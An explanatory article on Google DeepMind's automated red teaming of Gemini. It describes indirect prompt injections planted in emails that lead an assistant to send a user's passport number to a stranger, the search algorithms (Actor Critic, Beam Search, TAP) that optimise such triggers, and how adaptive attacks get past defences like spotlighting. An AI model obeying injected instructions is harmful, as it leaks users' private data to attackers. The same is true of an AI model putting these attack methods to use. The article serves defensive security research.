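# Google DeepMind's automated red teaming of Gemini

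## What is automated red teaming, and why does Google DeepMind use it on Gemini?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In automated red teaming (ART), AI models or search algorithms write the attacks instead of people. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs two ART systems on Gemini, its family of large language models. One searches for prompts that make Gemini give harmful or unhelpful answers, and the other searches for ways a third party could take control of Gemini while it is working for someone else.

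A stranger can take control of an AI assistant by sending its user an email. Suppose an assistant built on Gemini can read and send a user's email, and the user has mentioned a passport number while talking to it. The user then asks for a summary of recent messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction for the assistant to find the passport number in the conversation and send it to a given address. When the assistant fetches the message to summarise it, Gemini receives the user's request and the stranger's instruction as one run of text, and it emails the passport number to the stranger.

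Google DeepMind built its security testing around this scenario, which it described in an early 2025 Google blog post, *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. The passports are fictitious. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that generation of models, Gemini writes the practice conversations, including the private details. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private data and fails if it just summarises the email as the user asked.

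The attacker needs only the victim's email address, not a password or access to the account. But the attacker cannot see the conversation, so the planted text has to work whatever the user was talking about. Google points out that this makes the task harder than getting a model to say something it shouldn't.

### Jailbreaks and injections

The stranger's instruction is an indirect prompt injection, a malicious instruction placed in outside data (such as an email, a document or a web page) that a model reads while serving a user. Google credits the term to the security researcher Kai Greshake. The text of an injection is called a trigger.

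People often confuse indirect prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its own safety rules, for example by presenting a request for bomb-making instructions as part of a story. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and has done nothing unusual.

The target model is the model under attack, here a version of Gemini. The judge is the automatic check that determines whether an attack worked. It can be another model that evaluates the answer, or a fixed rule, such as checking whether Gemini sent out a passport number. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test cases in which the attack achieves its goal.

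### Why a safe model can still be insecure

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) is the Google DeepMind white paper with the fullest account of the email attacks. It distinguishes safety, which concerns harmful output in ordinary operation, from security, which concerns what happens when an adversary tries to manipulate the model.

Gemini's safety policies forbid child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. These rules all concern content, so someone who reads an exchange can, at least in principle, tell whether Gemini broke one.

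The email's instruction, "send the passport number to this address", doesn't violate those policies because it isn't hateful, explicit or dangerous. People might ask an assistant for exactly that when they book a flight. The instruction is illegitimate because a stranger wrote it, which the words alone may not reveal. A model that refused every harmful request could therefore still obey it. Shi and colleagues use this point to argue that injections need their own red teaming, separate from content testing.

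Training Gemini to be helpful may make this problem worse. Google DeepMind wants Gemini to fulfil a request whenever it can do so without violating a policy, and *Gemini 2.5* describes an effort to reduce refusals of harmless requests, which were too common in the 2.0 models. This aim is sensible when all the requests come from the user, but when some of the text comes from a stranger, the stranger can exploit Gemini's readiness to follow any instruction that looks reasonable.

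Safety and security overlap somewhat. A jailbreak looks like a security matter because it involves an adversary, but the damage is a harmful answer, which the safety policies cover. The distinction matters most for prompt injections, where the user can lose data even if everything passes a content check.

### Why people could not do it all by hand

The security team began by testing Gemini by hand and found its first successful injections that way. Shi and colleagues say this approach could not scale because the model's outputs vary randomly and new versions arrive quickly.

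A language model normally samples its words, so the same trigger may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If a trigger worked 30% of the time, for example, a tester who tried it three times would see three failures about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34) and might well discard a working attack. Estimating a success rate with any precision takes hundreds of runs. *Gemini 2.5* reports results on 500 simulated conversations that were not used to build the triggers, and it would be tedious to paste an email into each one and read the output by hand.

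When a new version of Gemini comes out, the old measurement no longer describes the model people are using. Triggers that failed before may now work, and vice versa, so the search has to start again.

Searching for triggers by hand is also slow. A person writes a trigger, submits it to Gemini, reads the response, works out what went wrong and rewrites the trigger. Google DeepMind calls this inefficient in *Gemini 2.5*, and replaced the person with algorithms that repeat these steps automatically. Automated attacks can also provide better evidence of robustness. If a tester fails to break Gemini in an afternoon, Gemini may be robust, or the tester may have run out of ideas. Google says it designed its automated attacks to be as strong as possible because a weak attack that fails reveals little about the system.

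For harmful content, the problem is mostly coverage. When Google tested Gemini Advanced, the chatbot built on its first generation of Gemini models, 164 employees from 65 offices in 24 countries sent it more than 1,400 queries and conversations. Google DeepMind says in *Gemini 2.5* that the automated system produces thousands of informative examples an hour in each area it covers, such as prompts that elicit unsafe or biased responses. The gap is wider than the difference between these counts, because the human count includes every query, and most of what a human tester types will not produce a failure.

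Many thousands of failures, unlike a few dozen, also give developers enough material to build a test set for the next version or to do adversarial training, in which they train a model on attacks paired with the behaviour they want in response. Google DeepMind uses its attacks for both. It still describes ART as a complement to human red teaming, and people write many of the policies that the judges apply.

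### Static and adaptive attacks

Automation matters most when there is a defence to test. Suppose Google adds a step in which Gemini checks its own answer for signs of manipulation. The quick way to evaluate that step is to count how many old triggers still work. These are static attacks, prepared without access to the defence. The slower way is to rerun the whole search with the defence switched on, so that each new trigger builds on what did and didn't get past the check. Attacks optimised against the defended model in this way are called adaptive attacks.

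Whether a defence looks effective can depend on whether it is tested with static or adaptive attacks. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the post that announced the white paper, reports that defences which did well against static attacks became much less effective against adaptive ones, and warns that static testing alone gives "a false sense of security". Real attackers can adapt too, so the adaptive result is the one that matters. Measuring it takes more work, because every combination of defence and model version needs its own search, which seems impractical for a team to do by hand.

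The programmer Simon Willison, in a commentary also titled *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, objected that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. His description is slightly inaccurate, since Google was attacking the assistant itself and not a filter in front of it, but the objection applies equally to a model that resists 99% of triggers. Google's blog post of the same title also says that no single defence will solve the problem, and it recommends combining red teaming with monitoring and ordinary security engineering, an approach usually called defence in depth.

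### Where the method came from

The idea of using one language model to attack another is older than Gemini, and much of it comes from the same laboratory. Perez, Huang and colleagues, most of whom worked at what was then called DeepMind, used this approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They wanted to avoid oversights like the one that forced Microsoft to take down its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into posting racist and sexual tweets. Human testers might catch such failures, but they are expensive, which limits the number and variety of test cases they write.

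In their method, an attacker model wrote test questions, a target chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the bad answers. The attacker and the target both came from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker's prompt was little more than the heading for a list of questions to ask someone. From this prompt, the attacker generated half a million questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the target's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

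Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for provoking offensive replies. In the most aggressive setting, the rate of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" An attacker that keeps repeating one trick is a poor guide to a model's weaknesses, however high its score, and later researchers put a lot of effort into this problem. Perez and colleagues also acknowledged that their method misses any kind of harm the classifier fails to recognise, so they offered it as an addition to manual testing.

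Two later papers tried to fix the lack of variety, and Google DeepMind cites both, alongside Perez and colleagues, as background to its own content testing. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, University College London and Oxford, forces variety by using a grid. One axis lists ten kinds of risk, such as criminal planning or self-harm, and the other lists ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for its combination. At every step, a model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit another, and a judge compares the target's responses to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell. The prompt that drew the less safe response stays in the cell. A single trick can't fill the grid unless it wins in each cell separately. After 2,000 steps against two of Meta's Llama models, about 92%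 of the prompts in the grid worked.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) divides automated red teaming into two steps. First, a language model generates many goals, each with its own test of success. For example, one goal is to make the target say that the user has won a car, and the test is whether the answer mentions winning a car. A separate attacker model then learns to achieve these goals, with extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones.

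Giving each goal its own test also let the method cover indirect prompt injections. A general classifier for unsafe text can judge whether a jailbreak worked, but an injection can aim at anything the user didn't want, even an answer in the wrong language, and no single classifier covers all of that. Beutel and colleagues believed their paper was the first to offer a method for automated red teaming of indirect injections, though they noted that others, including the Gemini 1.5 team, had already mentioned generating such attacks.

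### Google DeepMind's own work on Gemini

For the first Gemini models, in December 2023, people still did most of the red teaming that Google described in detail. Some testers played adversaries, ranging from unskilled people with a few hours to experts who could fine-tune models. They found that early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks and prompt injections. Others followed a more structured plan, drawing on outside expertise, to test whether failures affected some groups of people more than others. Google also already used automated red teaming to produce some of the harmful queries for safety training.

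Shi and colleagues say the automated security attacks began in early 2024, and the team has run them on successive versions of Gemini since then. The blog post of early 2025 described the email scenario and three attack algorithms. The white paper followed in May, with tests of defences and the first full account of adversarial training against injections. In July, the *Gemini 2.5* report covered both the content system and the security system under the heading "Automated Red Teaming".

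Other laboratories have since put far more computing power into the attacker. As of that report, the attackers in Google DeepMind's content system were Gemini models working from prompts. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained for the job from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models, making it the largest published safety run of its kind. In one test against an agent running a vending machine business, the attacker tried many messages in simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to change the price of any item to 50 cents.

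## How do the systems generate and score attacks on Gemini?

Google DeepMind set up its content-safety system as a game between attackers and a target. The attackers are Gemini models instructed to make the target fail. An attacker writes a message, the target replies, and judges score the reply. The attackers receive the score as a reward and use it to improve their next attempt.

The attackers work from prompts and get no extra training, so the reward probably works through the prompt too. For instance, the prompt might show an attacker which of its earlier messages scored well, but *Gemini 2.5* doesn't explain this step. Perez and colleagues, by contrast, used the reward to retrain their attacker.

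Like a user, the attacking systems send Gemini prompts in ordinary language and receive its replies, with no access to its internal parameters. Google DeepMind chose this setup so that the attacks would resemble real use. It rules out some stronger methods, such as using the parameters to calculate which odd string of characters would push the model towards a harmful answer. That seems acceptable for content testing, since most people who get a bad answer from Gemini will have typed normal sentences.

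### Seeds and judges

Google DeepMind gives the attackers and judges starting material, which it calls seeds. An attacker told only to "find something harmful" would probably keep using the same few tricks. Seeds can be policy guidelines, topics in the news that internal teams assess for possible risks, or past escalations (problems serious enough that someone passed them up for review). During an election, for example, a seed might lead an attacker to ask loaded questions about a candidate and a judge to check whether Gemini took sides.

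Policy experts write some of the guidelines. Gemini writes others, which people review before the system uses them. The review matters because the same guideline can direct both the attackers and the judges. If Gemini wrote a rule that wrongly treated all discussion of medication as dangerous, the attackers would try to elicit harmless medical answers and the judges would reward them for succeeding.

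The judges are a mix of prompted and fine-tuned Gemini models. A prompted judge applies a written policy to the reply, so the policy can be changed by editing its text. A fine-tuned judge is trained further on examples, which can teach it distinctions that are hard to write down, but someone has to supply the examples.

Even a judge with a low error rate can flag more harmless replies than real failures when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies break a policy, and a judge catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the harmless replies. That adds 198 false alarms, so fewer than a third of the 288 flagged replies are real violations. The attackers would get the same reward for a false alarm as for a real failure, and might learn to produce more false alarms. When Google DeepMind staff reviewed content flagged by its other automated safety tests, they found that the overwhelming majority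 was either a false positive or not egregious.

Because the judges determine what counts as a failure, Google DeepMind can use the same system to find other kinds of failure by changing the judges and seeds. It has extended the system from policy violations to tone, helpfulness and neutrality. To test helpfulness, an attacker looks for reasonable requests that Gemini refuses or handles badly. To test tone, it could look for questions that make Gemini lecture the user or assume bad intent. These tests are important alongside safety tests because a model could pass every safety test by refusing all requests, which would make it useless.

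The system produces thousands of examples an hour, but a thousand of them may share one underlying weakness. Google DeepMind does say that the system found new problems before releases and helped the company revise its policies.

A count of violations also doesn't measure how severe each one is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report on a much later model, assesses both the severity of jailbreaks and the model's robustness to them, and gives separate results for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm.

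### What the injection attacker wants

In the email tests, an attack succeeds if it makes Gemini write a particular function call with the user's private data in it, so the security system doesn't need a judge that understands policy. A function call is structured text that other software reads and carries out, for example by sending an email with the recipient and body given in the call. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* assumes that this software will execute any call Gemini writes, so the testers can count an attack as successful without sending a real email.

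When Gemini fetches the user's emails, the attacker's message enters its context, which is all the text it can read at that point. The context also holds the private data, either from earlier in the conversation or from the fetched emails. Gemini's next output determines whether the attack succeeds.

The attacker controls only the trigger. They may have a good idea of what the user will ask, since plenty of people regularly ask an assistant to summarise their unread email, and they may know roughly which tools Gemini can call. But they don't know the private data. The best trigger is therefore the one with the highest average success across all the private data and user requests it might meet. In symbols:

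best trigger = argmaxₜ E[ A( M(u, d, t), d ) ]

Here t is the trigger, u is the user's request and d is the private data. M(u, d, t) is what Gemini writes when all three are in its context. A is the judge, which returns 1 if the output contains the attacker's function call with the private data in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. E means the average over the requests and data that occur in real use, and argmaxₜ means the t that makes this average as large as possible. Since A is always 1 or 0, its average is the fraction of attacks that succeed, which is the trigger's true success rate. The attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of it.

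The judge counts an attack as successful only if Gemini writes the call with the correct passport number in it. The attack fails if Gemini promises to send the number but never writes the call, or writes the call with a placeholder instead of the number. This rule makes the result easy to check and hard to dispute. It can also undercount how often Gemini is fooled, because the attack still fails if Gemini tries to follow the stranger's instructions but gets a digit wrong.

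Shi and colleagues focus on triggers that work across many conversations because these worry them most. An attacker could write one such trigger with little effort and send it to many people at once. The full evaluation also includes attacks with other aims, such as getting Gemini to make a financial transaction on the user's behalf.

### What the attacker can see

Nobody can calculate the average in the formula, because nobody has a list of everyone's secrets and requests. The attacker has to practise on a sample of fictional secrets and requests and hope that the trigger also works on real ones. Shi and colleagues consider two levels of access to the target during this practice.

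An attacker with blackbox access sees only Gemini's final output. The natural quantity to minimise is the failure rate, the fraction of practice conversations in which the judge returns 0.

With graybox access, the attacker can also see or estimate the probability Gemini assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The attacker can use these probabilities to calculate how likely Gemini was to write the malicious call, even when it wrote something else, and then minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability of success in each practice conversation.

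The extra information helps most at the start, when every attack is failing. Suppose one trigger succeeds in 0.1% of conversations and another in 2%. In a test on ten conversations, both will probably fail every time, so a blackbox attacker can't tell which is better. The graybox attacker gets a loss of 6.9 for the first trigger and 3.9 for the second, so it can pick the second to work on.

Graybox access gives the attacker probabilities that companies don't usually share with outsiders. Shi and colleagues argue that it is still realistic because outsiders can often approximate a model's loss indirectly. It also suits the exercise, since Google wants its attacks to be as strong as possible.

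### The practice and test conversations

Google DeepMind made 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario. The scenarios involve email and calendar tools and vary the private item, which can be a passport number, a social security number or a reset token (a code for regaining access to an account).

The team splits the conversations into training, validation and test sets. The attack algorithm builds its triggers on the training set, and the validation set helps the team see which ones work on new conversations. The test set provides the 500 cases for the final measurement. Without this separation, a trigger could score well just because it suited the training conversations, for example by referring to a holiday that several of the fictional users had discussed.

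If a trigger's true success rate is 50%, the ASR measured on 500 cases will usually fall within about four percentage points of it. A difference of a point or two between models could therefore easily be chance, but a difference of 20 points is very unlikely to be.

*Gemini 2.5* reports the attack success rate (ASR) of the best trigger that each attack found. A real attacker would send the trigger that works and discard the rest, so an average over all the triggers would be misleadingly low.

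These tests measure the model alone, but the Gemini that people use has other protections, which change how often attacks succeed. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a test that includes the surrounding product. Google simulates attacks on Workspace apps such as Gmail and Docs, once with a given defence on and once with it off, and compares the results. This is closer to what a user would experience, but testing the model alone is a better way to find out whether Gemini itself can distinguish a third party's instructions from the user's.

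### Four ways to write a trigger

Google DeepMind uses several attacks because they try different kinds of text. A model that resists a persuasive email may still be vulnerable to a string of gibberish, and vice versa.

**Actor Critic** is named after a reinforcement learning method in which an actor proposes actions and a critic evaluates them. Here, the actor is a language model that the attacker controls. The actor writes a trigger, and the attacker places it in a practice email and gets a score from the target's output probabilities. The actor then uses the score to rewrite the trigger, and the loop repeats until it produces one that works across conversations. Because a language model rewrites the triggers, they stay readable, and they tend to become more persuasive as the search goes on.

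**Beam Search** starts with a blunt trigger that asks Gemini to email the private information to the attacker. If Gemini treats the request as suspicious and doesn't comply, the algorithm adds random tokens to the end and measures the probability of success again. It keeps the tokens only if the probability rose. The finished trigger is the blunt request followed by tokens that look like nonsense to a human reader. These can work because every token in the context affects the model's output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token endings, which is too many to try, so the algorithm relies on finding small improvements one after another.

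**Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** needs only the text of Gemini's output. Mehrotra and colleagues designed it for jailbreaks, and Google DeepMind adapted it to injections. An attacker model writes several variations of a trigger, which form the branches of a tree. The algorithm tries them on the target, discards all but the most promising, and grows new branches from those. The triggers often use creative devices such as role play.

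Google DeepMind's version of TAP identifies promising branches by measuring how close each attack came to working. It uses edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn Gemini's output into the desired function call. If Gemini writes the right call but leaves out a nine-digit passport number, the distance is nine. The distance is much larger if Gemini writes a summary of the email instead.

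Edit distance measures spelling, though, not how close Gemini came to obeying. Suppose the desired call is 80 characters long. A refusal of 40 characters is at most 80 edits away. A 600-character reply that discusses the email at length and ends with an almost perfect call is at least 520 edits away, because the extra text would have to be deleted. If the algorithm compared whole replies, the refusal would score better. A model that graded the replies could in principle detect the difference, but Shi and colleagues report that scoring with a model failed.

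Unlike the other attacks, **Linear Generation** is mainly used to supply training data. It has a model rewrite triggers that already succeed into thousands of varied ones. A search algorithm alone is a poor source of such data because it tends to settle on one trick and refine it. A model trained on a thousand copies of that trick might learn to recognise only its wording.

Google has since added a similar step to its work on Workspace. According to Gavish, staff catalogue new attacks from human testers, automated red teaming, outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, and public disclosures. They reproduce each attack and check that it isn't a duplicate. A tool called Simula then generates variants of it, which Google splits into training and validation sets. Gavish says this workflow has increased synthetic data generation by 75%.

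### One trigger from start to finish

This example of an Actor Critic attack in the passport scenario uses invented numbers. The first trigger is a plain request to send the user's passport number to an outside address. The algorithm inserts it into the email that Gemini fetches in each conversation of a training batch. Gemini summarises the email every time, sometimes warning the user that it looks suspicious. The judge returns 0 for the whole batch.

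The probability of the malicious call is very low, but slightly higher in some conversations than in others. The actor receives the score and tries again. It might present the request as a routine step that the assistant has to complete before it can summarise anything. The score improves, although the judge still returns only zeros. The actor keeps this idea and changes the wording, and some rounds later Gemini writes the call in one conversation, with the correct passport number.

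That trigger may have worked by chance or because of something specific to that conversation. The search continues until a version works in many of the training conversations and also works on the validation set. The testers then insert it, unchanged, into the 500 test conversations. If Gemini writes the correct call in 300 of them, the trigger has an ASR of 60%. If no other Actor Critic trigger did better, 60% is also the ASR for that attack on that version of Gemini.

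### Why the score is a poor guide

In this example the score rose steadily until the attack worked, but real searches are less steady. An attack either succeeds or fails, so the judge's verdicts can't guide the search until a trigger first succeeds. Until then, the algorithm has to rely on a substitute score. Shi and colleagues found that the substitute score they used for Actor Critic predicts success poorly.

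That score is the average log-probability of the malicious call minus the average log-probability of a refusal. It should rise as Gemini moves from refusing towards obeying, because the call should become more likely and the refusal less likely. But the score can also rise in several ways without the attack getting any better.

Gemini can do things other than obey or refuse. If a rewritten trigger sounds less suspicious, Gemini may stop refusing and just summarise the email as the user asked. The score then improves because a refusal has become less likely, even though Gemini is no more likely to leak the passport number.

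Another problem with averaging over tokens is that it can favour a function call over a refusal that Gemini is more likely to write. This can happen because function calls contain a lot of predictable text, such as the brackets and field names that follow the name of the email function. Suppose the call has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and a refusal has 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The call gets the better score because its average is higher. But the probability of the whole call is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.01%, while the probability of the whole refusal is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, which makes the refusal about 45 times more likely.

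Averaging log-probabilities across conversations can also rank triggers in the wrong order. Suppose one trigger has a 50% chance of working in half of all conversations and a one-in-a-million chance in the rest, so it succeeds about 25% of the time. A second trigger has a 1% chance in every conversation. The average log-probability is about −7.3 for the first trigger and −4.6 for the second, so an algorithm guided by this average would discard the first trigger, even though it is far more dangerous.

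Finally, the calculation is based on one exact wording of the call, but Gemini can leak the data in other words. It might add a subject line or a polite greeting, and the judge could still find the attacker's address and the correct passport number. An attack can therefore have a considerable chance of success even when the probability of that exact wording is tiny.

Shi and colleagues found a similar gap in best-of-N attacks, which try many random variations of a prompt and keep whichever works. The probabilities had little correlation with the attack success rate (ASR). An attack can therefore miss a working trigger by following its score in the wrong direction.

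## What did the attacks find, and did training on them help?

Google DeepMind published its most detailed results in 2025, for Gemini models from 1.5 to 2.5. Training on the attacks made prompt injections much less successful on average, but the best attack on each trained model still worked more than half the time. Harmful answers also became rarer, though the published figures don't show how much of that came from the training. Google has since released newer models, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for example, lists automated red teaming among its tests without giving success rates.

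### Harmful and unhelpful answers

*Gemini 2.5* reports how often the content attackers got two kinds of failure out of five models. Lower is better.

| Failure | 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 38.3% | 43.5% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Unhelpful answers | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% |

These rates, including the 24.3%, were measured under attack, so they don't show how often ordinary users' questions get a dangerous answer. *Gemini 2.5* reports that overall violation rates "remained low" in separate pre-release tests, which a group outside the development team ran on prompts it kept from the developers.

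Nearly all the improvement on dangerous content came between the 1.5 and 2.0 models. The rate rose slightly from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, from 25.2% to 26.9%. This rise might be due to chance, but readers can't check because the report gives no sample sizes. A gap of up to about four points could easily be noise with 1,000 attempts on each model, while a gap of 1.7 points would probably be real with 10,000.

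The report also doesn't specify whether the same attackers attacked all five models. The attackers are also Gemini models, and if newer and better ones attacked the newer targets, the table understates the progress.

Google DeepMind presents the steady fall in unhelpful answers as its main example of what automated red teaming (ART) can do. But in another table in the same report, 2.0 Flash did 13.2% worse than 1.5 Flash on a fixed set of automated tests of helpfulness and instruction following, which fits the 2.0 models' excessive refusals. Under ART, 2.0 Flash looked slightly more helpful than 1.5 Flash. The attackers were presumably finding different failures from those in the fixed set, so it is risky to treat either number as a measure of general helpfulness.

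On the fixed English-language tests, 2.5 Pro had only 0.9% fewer policy violations than 1.5 Pro, while the ART figure for dangerous content fell by 19 points. These results are compatible because the fixed tests cover the content policies generally, and dangerous content is just one of them. Staff reviewed the violations in the fixed tests and found them concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction.

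None of this isolates the effect of training on the attacks. Google DeepMind turned ART's findings into training data, but it also filtered the pre-training data and changed how it rewarded the models. To separate these effects, it would need to compare Gemini 2.5 with a version trained the same way but without the ART examples.

### Injections against an undefended model

The evidence on prompt injections is better, because *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports results with and without particular defences. Its baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no adversarial training against injections.

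In every setting that Shi and colleagues tried, at least one attack on Gemini had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%. A highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to produce, and an attacker would pay that only once, however many people they emailed it to.

### Eight ways to protect the model from outside

The obvious first response is to leave the model alone and put something around it. Shi and colleagues tested eight such defences. Four of them change what Gemini reads:

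- In-context learning shows Gemini examples of injections together with the right way to respond.
- Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, so that Gemini can tell it apart from the user's request.
- Paraphrasing rewrites the retrieved text before Gemini sees it, which should scramble any trigger that depends on exact wording.
- Warning adds a written caution to the prompt.

The other four check the input or the output:

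- A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds very improbable, such as a string of random tokens.
- A retrieved data classifier looks for injections in the text that Gemini fetches.
- Self-reflection has Gemini examine its own response for signs of manipulation.
- A user instruction classifier checks the response against what the user asked for.

Some of these defenses have predictable weaknesses. A perplexity filter should catch the gibberish that Beam Search adds to its triggers, but it is less likely to catch attacks from Actor Critic and TAP, which write ordinary sentences. Paraphrasing has a similar weakness, because a persuasive argument can still work when reworded.

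Shi and colleagues tested each defence with static triggers, found against undefended Gemini, and with adaptive triggers, found by an attacker who knew about the defence. Under the Actor Critic attack, Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate to 18.0% in the static test, but the rate was 82.4% in the adaptive test. A developer who ran only the static test would have greatly overestimated how well Spotlighting protects against an attacker who knows about it.

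Across eight defences and three attacks, the adaptive version did better than the static one in 15 of 24 comparisons and equally well in one.

In the remaining eight cases, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, even though the adaptive attacker had seen the defence. This is probably because a search can fail to find a trigger that exists, and a defence makes the search harder as well as the attack. For instance, if a classifier blocks every early attempt, the attacker gets the same result each time and has little idea which trigger to improve. The static triggers come from an easier search against the undefended model, and some of them happen to get past the defence anyway.

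A real attacker could try the old triggers before searching for new ones and keep whichever worked best, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of the danger. The higher rate is still a lower bound, because a better search might find more effective triggers.

The Warning defence and the user instruction classifier held up best. The classifier probably did well because it compares Gemini's action with the user's request, and the attacker has trouble influencing that comparison. If the user asked for a summary and Gemini is about to email a stranger, the two don't match, however persuasive the trigger was. But the mismatch is easy to spot partly because the test requests are so simple. A user who says "deal with my inbox" has arguably authorised sending emails, so the comparison would give the classifier much less evidence of an attack.

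The Warning defence depends on Gemini giving the caution more weight than the trigger. This may work well when the caution describes the danger accurately, as it can when the designers know which attack is coming. It's less clear that it would work against an attacker who wants something the caution doesn't mention. Results for prompt sandwiching, a related defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, also give some reason for doubt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that the attack success rate against both sandwiching and Spotlighting could be as low as 1% with static attacks but rose above 95% with adaptive ones.

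### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacks

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Google DeepMind also calls it "model hardening". The training data took three steps to make.

The first step was to generate varied conversations in which a user makes a request that requires Gemini to fetch outside data. Variety matters because a model trained only on examples with passport numbers might learn to protect only passport numbers.

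The second was to put strong triggers into the fetched data. ART's attacks supply triggers that work on Gemini. Training on weak ones would help little, because Gemini already ignores them.

The third was to pair each attack with a safe response and filter out any unsafe responses before training. A safe response does what the user originally asked and ignores the injected instruction. Having Gemini refuse whenever it notices something suspicious would be simpler, but then any stranger could stop the assistant from working by sending a suspicious email.

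Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and gets a reward for good ones. Fine-tuning shows the model what to do in prepared cases, and reinforcement learning can also correct mistakes in the model's own responses.

Shi and colleagues left the calendar tool out of the training, which let them test whether Gemini had learned to distrust instructions in retrieved data generally or had only learned to recognize attacks in the tools it trained on.

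### What the training achieved

The main test used three attacks (Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP) in two scenarios (email and calendar). Training lowered the mean attack success rate across the six attack-scenario pairs from 89.4% to 42.1%. That is a drop of 47 percentage points, or about 53% in relative terms, though the white paper calls it a 47% reduction.

The mean is a strange thing to care about, though, because it describes an attacker who picks a method at random. A real one would use whichever method works best, and after the training that was TAP:

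| ASR | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all six pairs | 89.4% | 42.1% |
| TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |

Across the four pairs without TAP, these figures average about 84% before training and about 26% after. So the training worked well against Actor Critic and Beam Search, fairly well against TAP on email, and hardly at all against TAP on the calendar.

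The calendar result is the most worrying, since the calendar was the tool that Gemini hadn't trained on. People will connect assistants to many tools that no training set includes. If the protection doesn't carry over to those tools, an attacker can look for one that the training missed. One result can't establish that the lack of calendar training was the reason, because the calendar scenario may be harder to defend in other ways. TAP already succeeded every time in that scenario before the training.

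Shi and colleagues also ran a static test on 1,799 prompts, where the same kind of training gave a much more impressive result, reducing the ASR from 92% to 18%. The difference is to be expected from the tests of the eight defences, since TAP, unlike a fixed set of prompts, can adapt to the trained model.

The 18% figure is still meaningful, because many attackers will copy a trigger they found online and never adapt it, and the training should stop most of them. But it doesn't estimate what a determined attacker could do.

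### Why was the stronger model weaker?

Gemini 2.5 comes in a larger version, Pro, and a smaller, cheaper one, Flash. *Gemini 2.5* compares both with earlier models in the email scenario, using the best trigger each attack found. The figures for the 1.5 models are calculated from the changes the report lists.

| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
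| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Both 2.5 models resisted all three attacks better than their 1.5 counterparts, and the report credits the adversarial training. The training probably explains most of the improvement, but some may come from other differences between generations. Such differences can evidently have large effects, since Actor Critic's ASR fell 28 points and TAP's rose 16 between 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, before Google DeepMind had added this training.

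Pro was weaker than Flash against Actor Critic and much weaker against Beam Search, but stronger against TAP. The highest attack success rate was 63.8% for Pro and 53.6% for Flash, so an attacker with all three methods would do somewhat better against Pro.

The report concludes that Pro's greater capability limits how much the defences can help. This makes sense, because a more capable model is better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's, and may go along with an elaborate role play that a simpler model would not understand. The report gives the same explanation for why 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, had a lower ASR than 2.0 Flash under Actor Critic (52.0%) and TAP (64.8%).

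But that explanation doesn't fit the 2.5 results very well. TAP, which relies most on creative stories, did 23 points worse against Pro than against Flash. If capability made a model more vulnerable to such stories, TAP should have done better against Pro. The attack that gained the most against Pro was Beam Search, which relies on random tokens and doesn't need the model to understand anything clever.

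Luck in the search could explain part of the pattern. The 500 test conversations measure a trigger's ASR fairly accurately, but they can't show whether another search would have found a better trigger. Beam Search's 4.2% ASR on Flash might mean that Flash is nearly immune to this attack, or that the search got stuck. Repeating each search several times would help distinguish these explanations.

### Adding a warning to the trained model

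The most encouraging result came when Shi and colleagues added the Warning defence to the adversarially trained model, which cut the TAP attack's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%.

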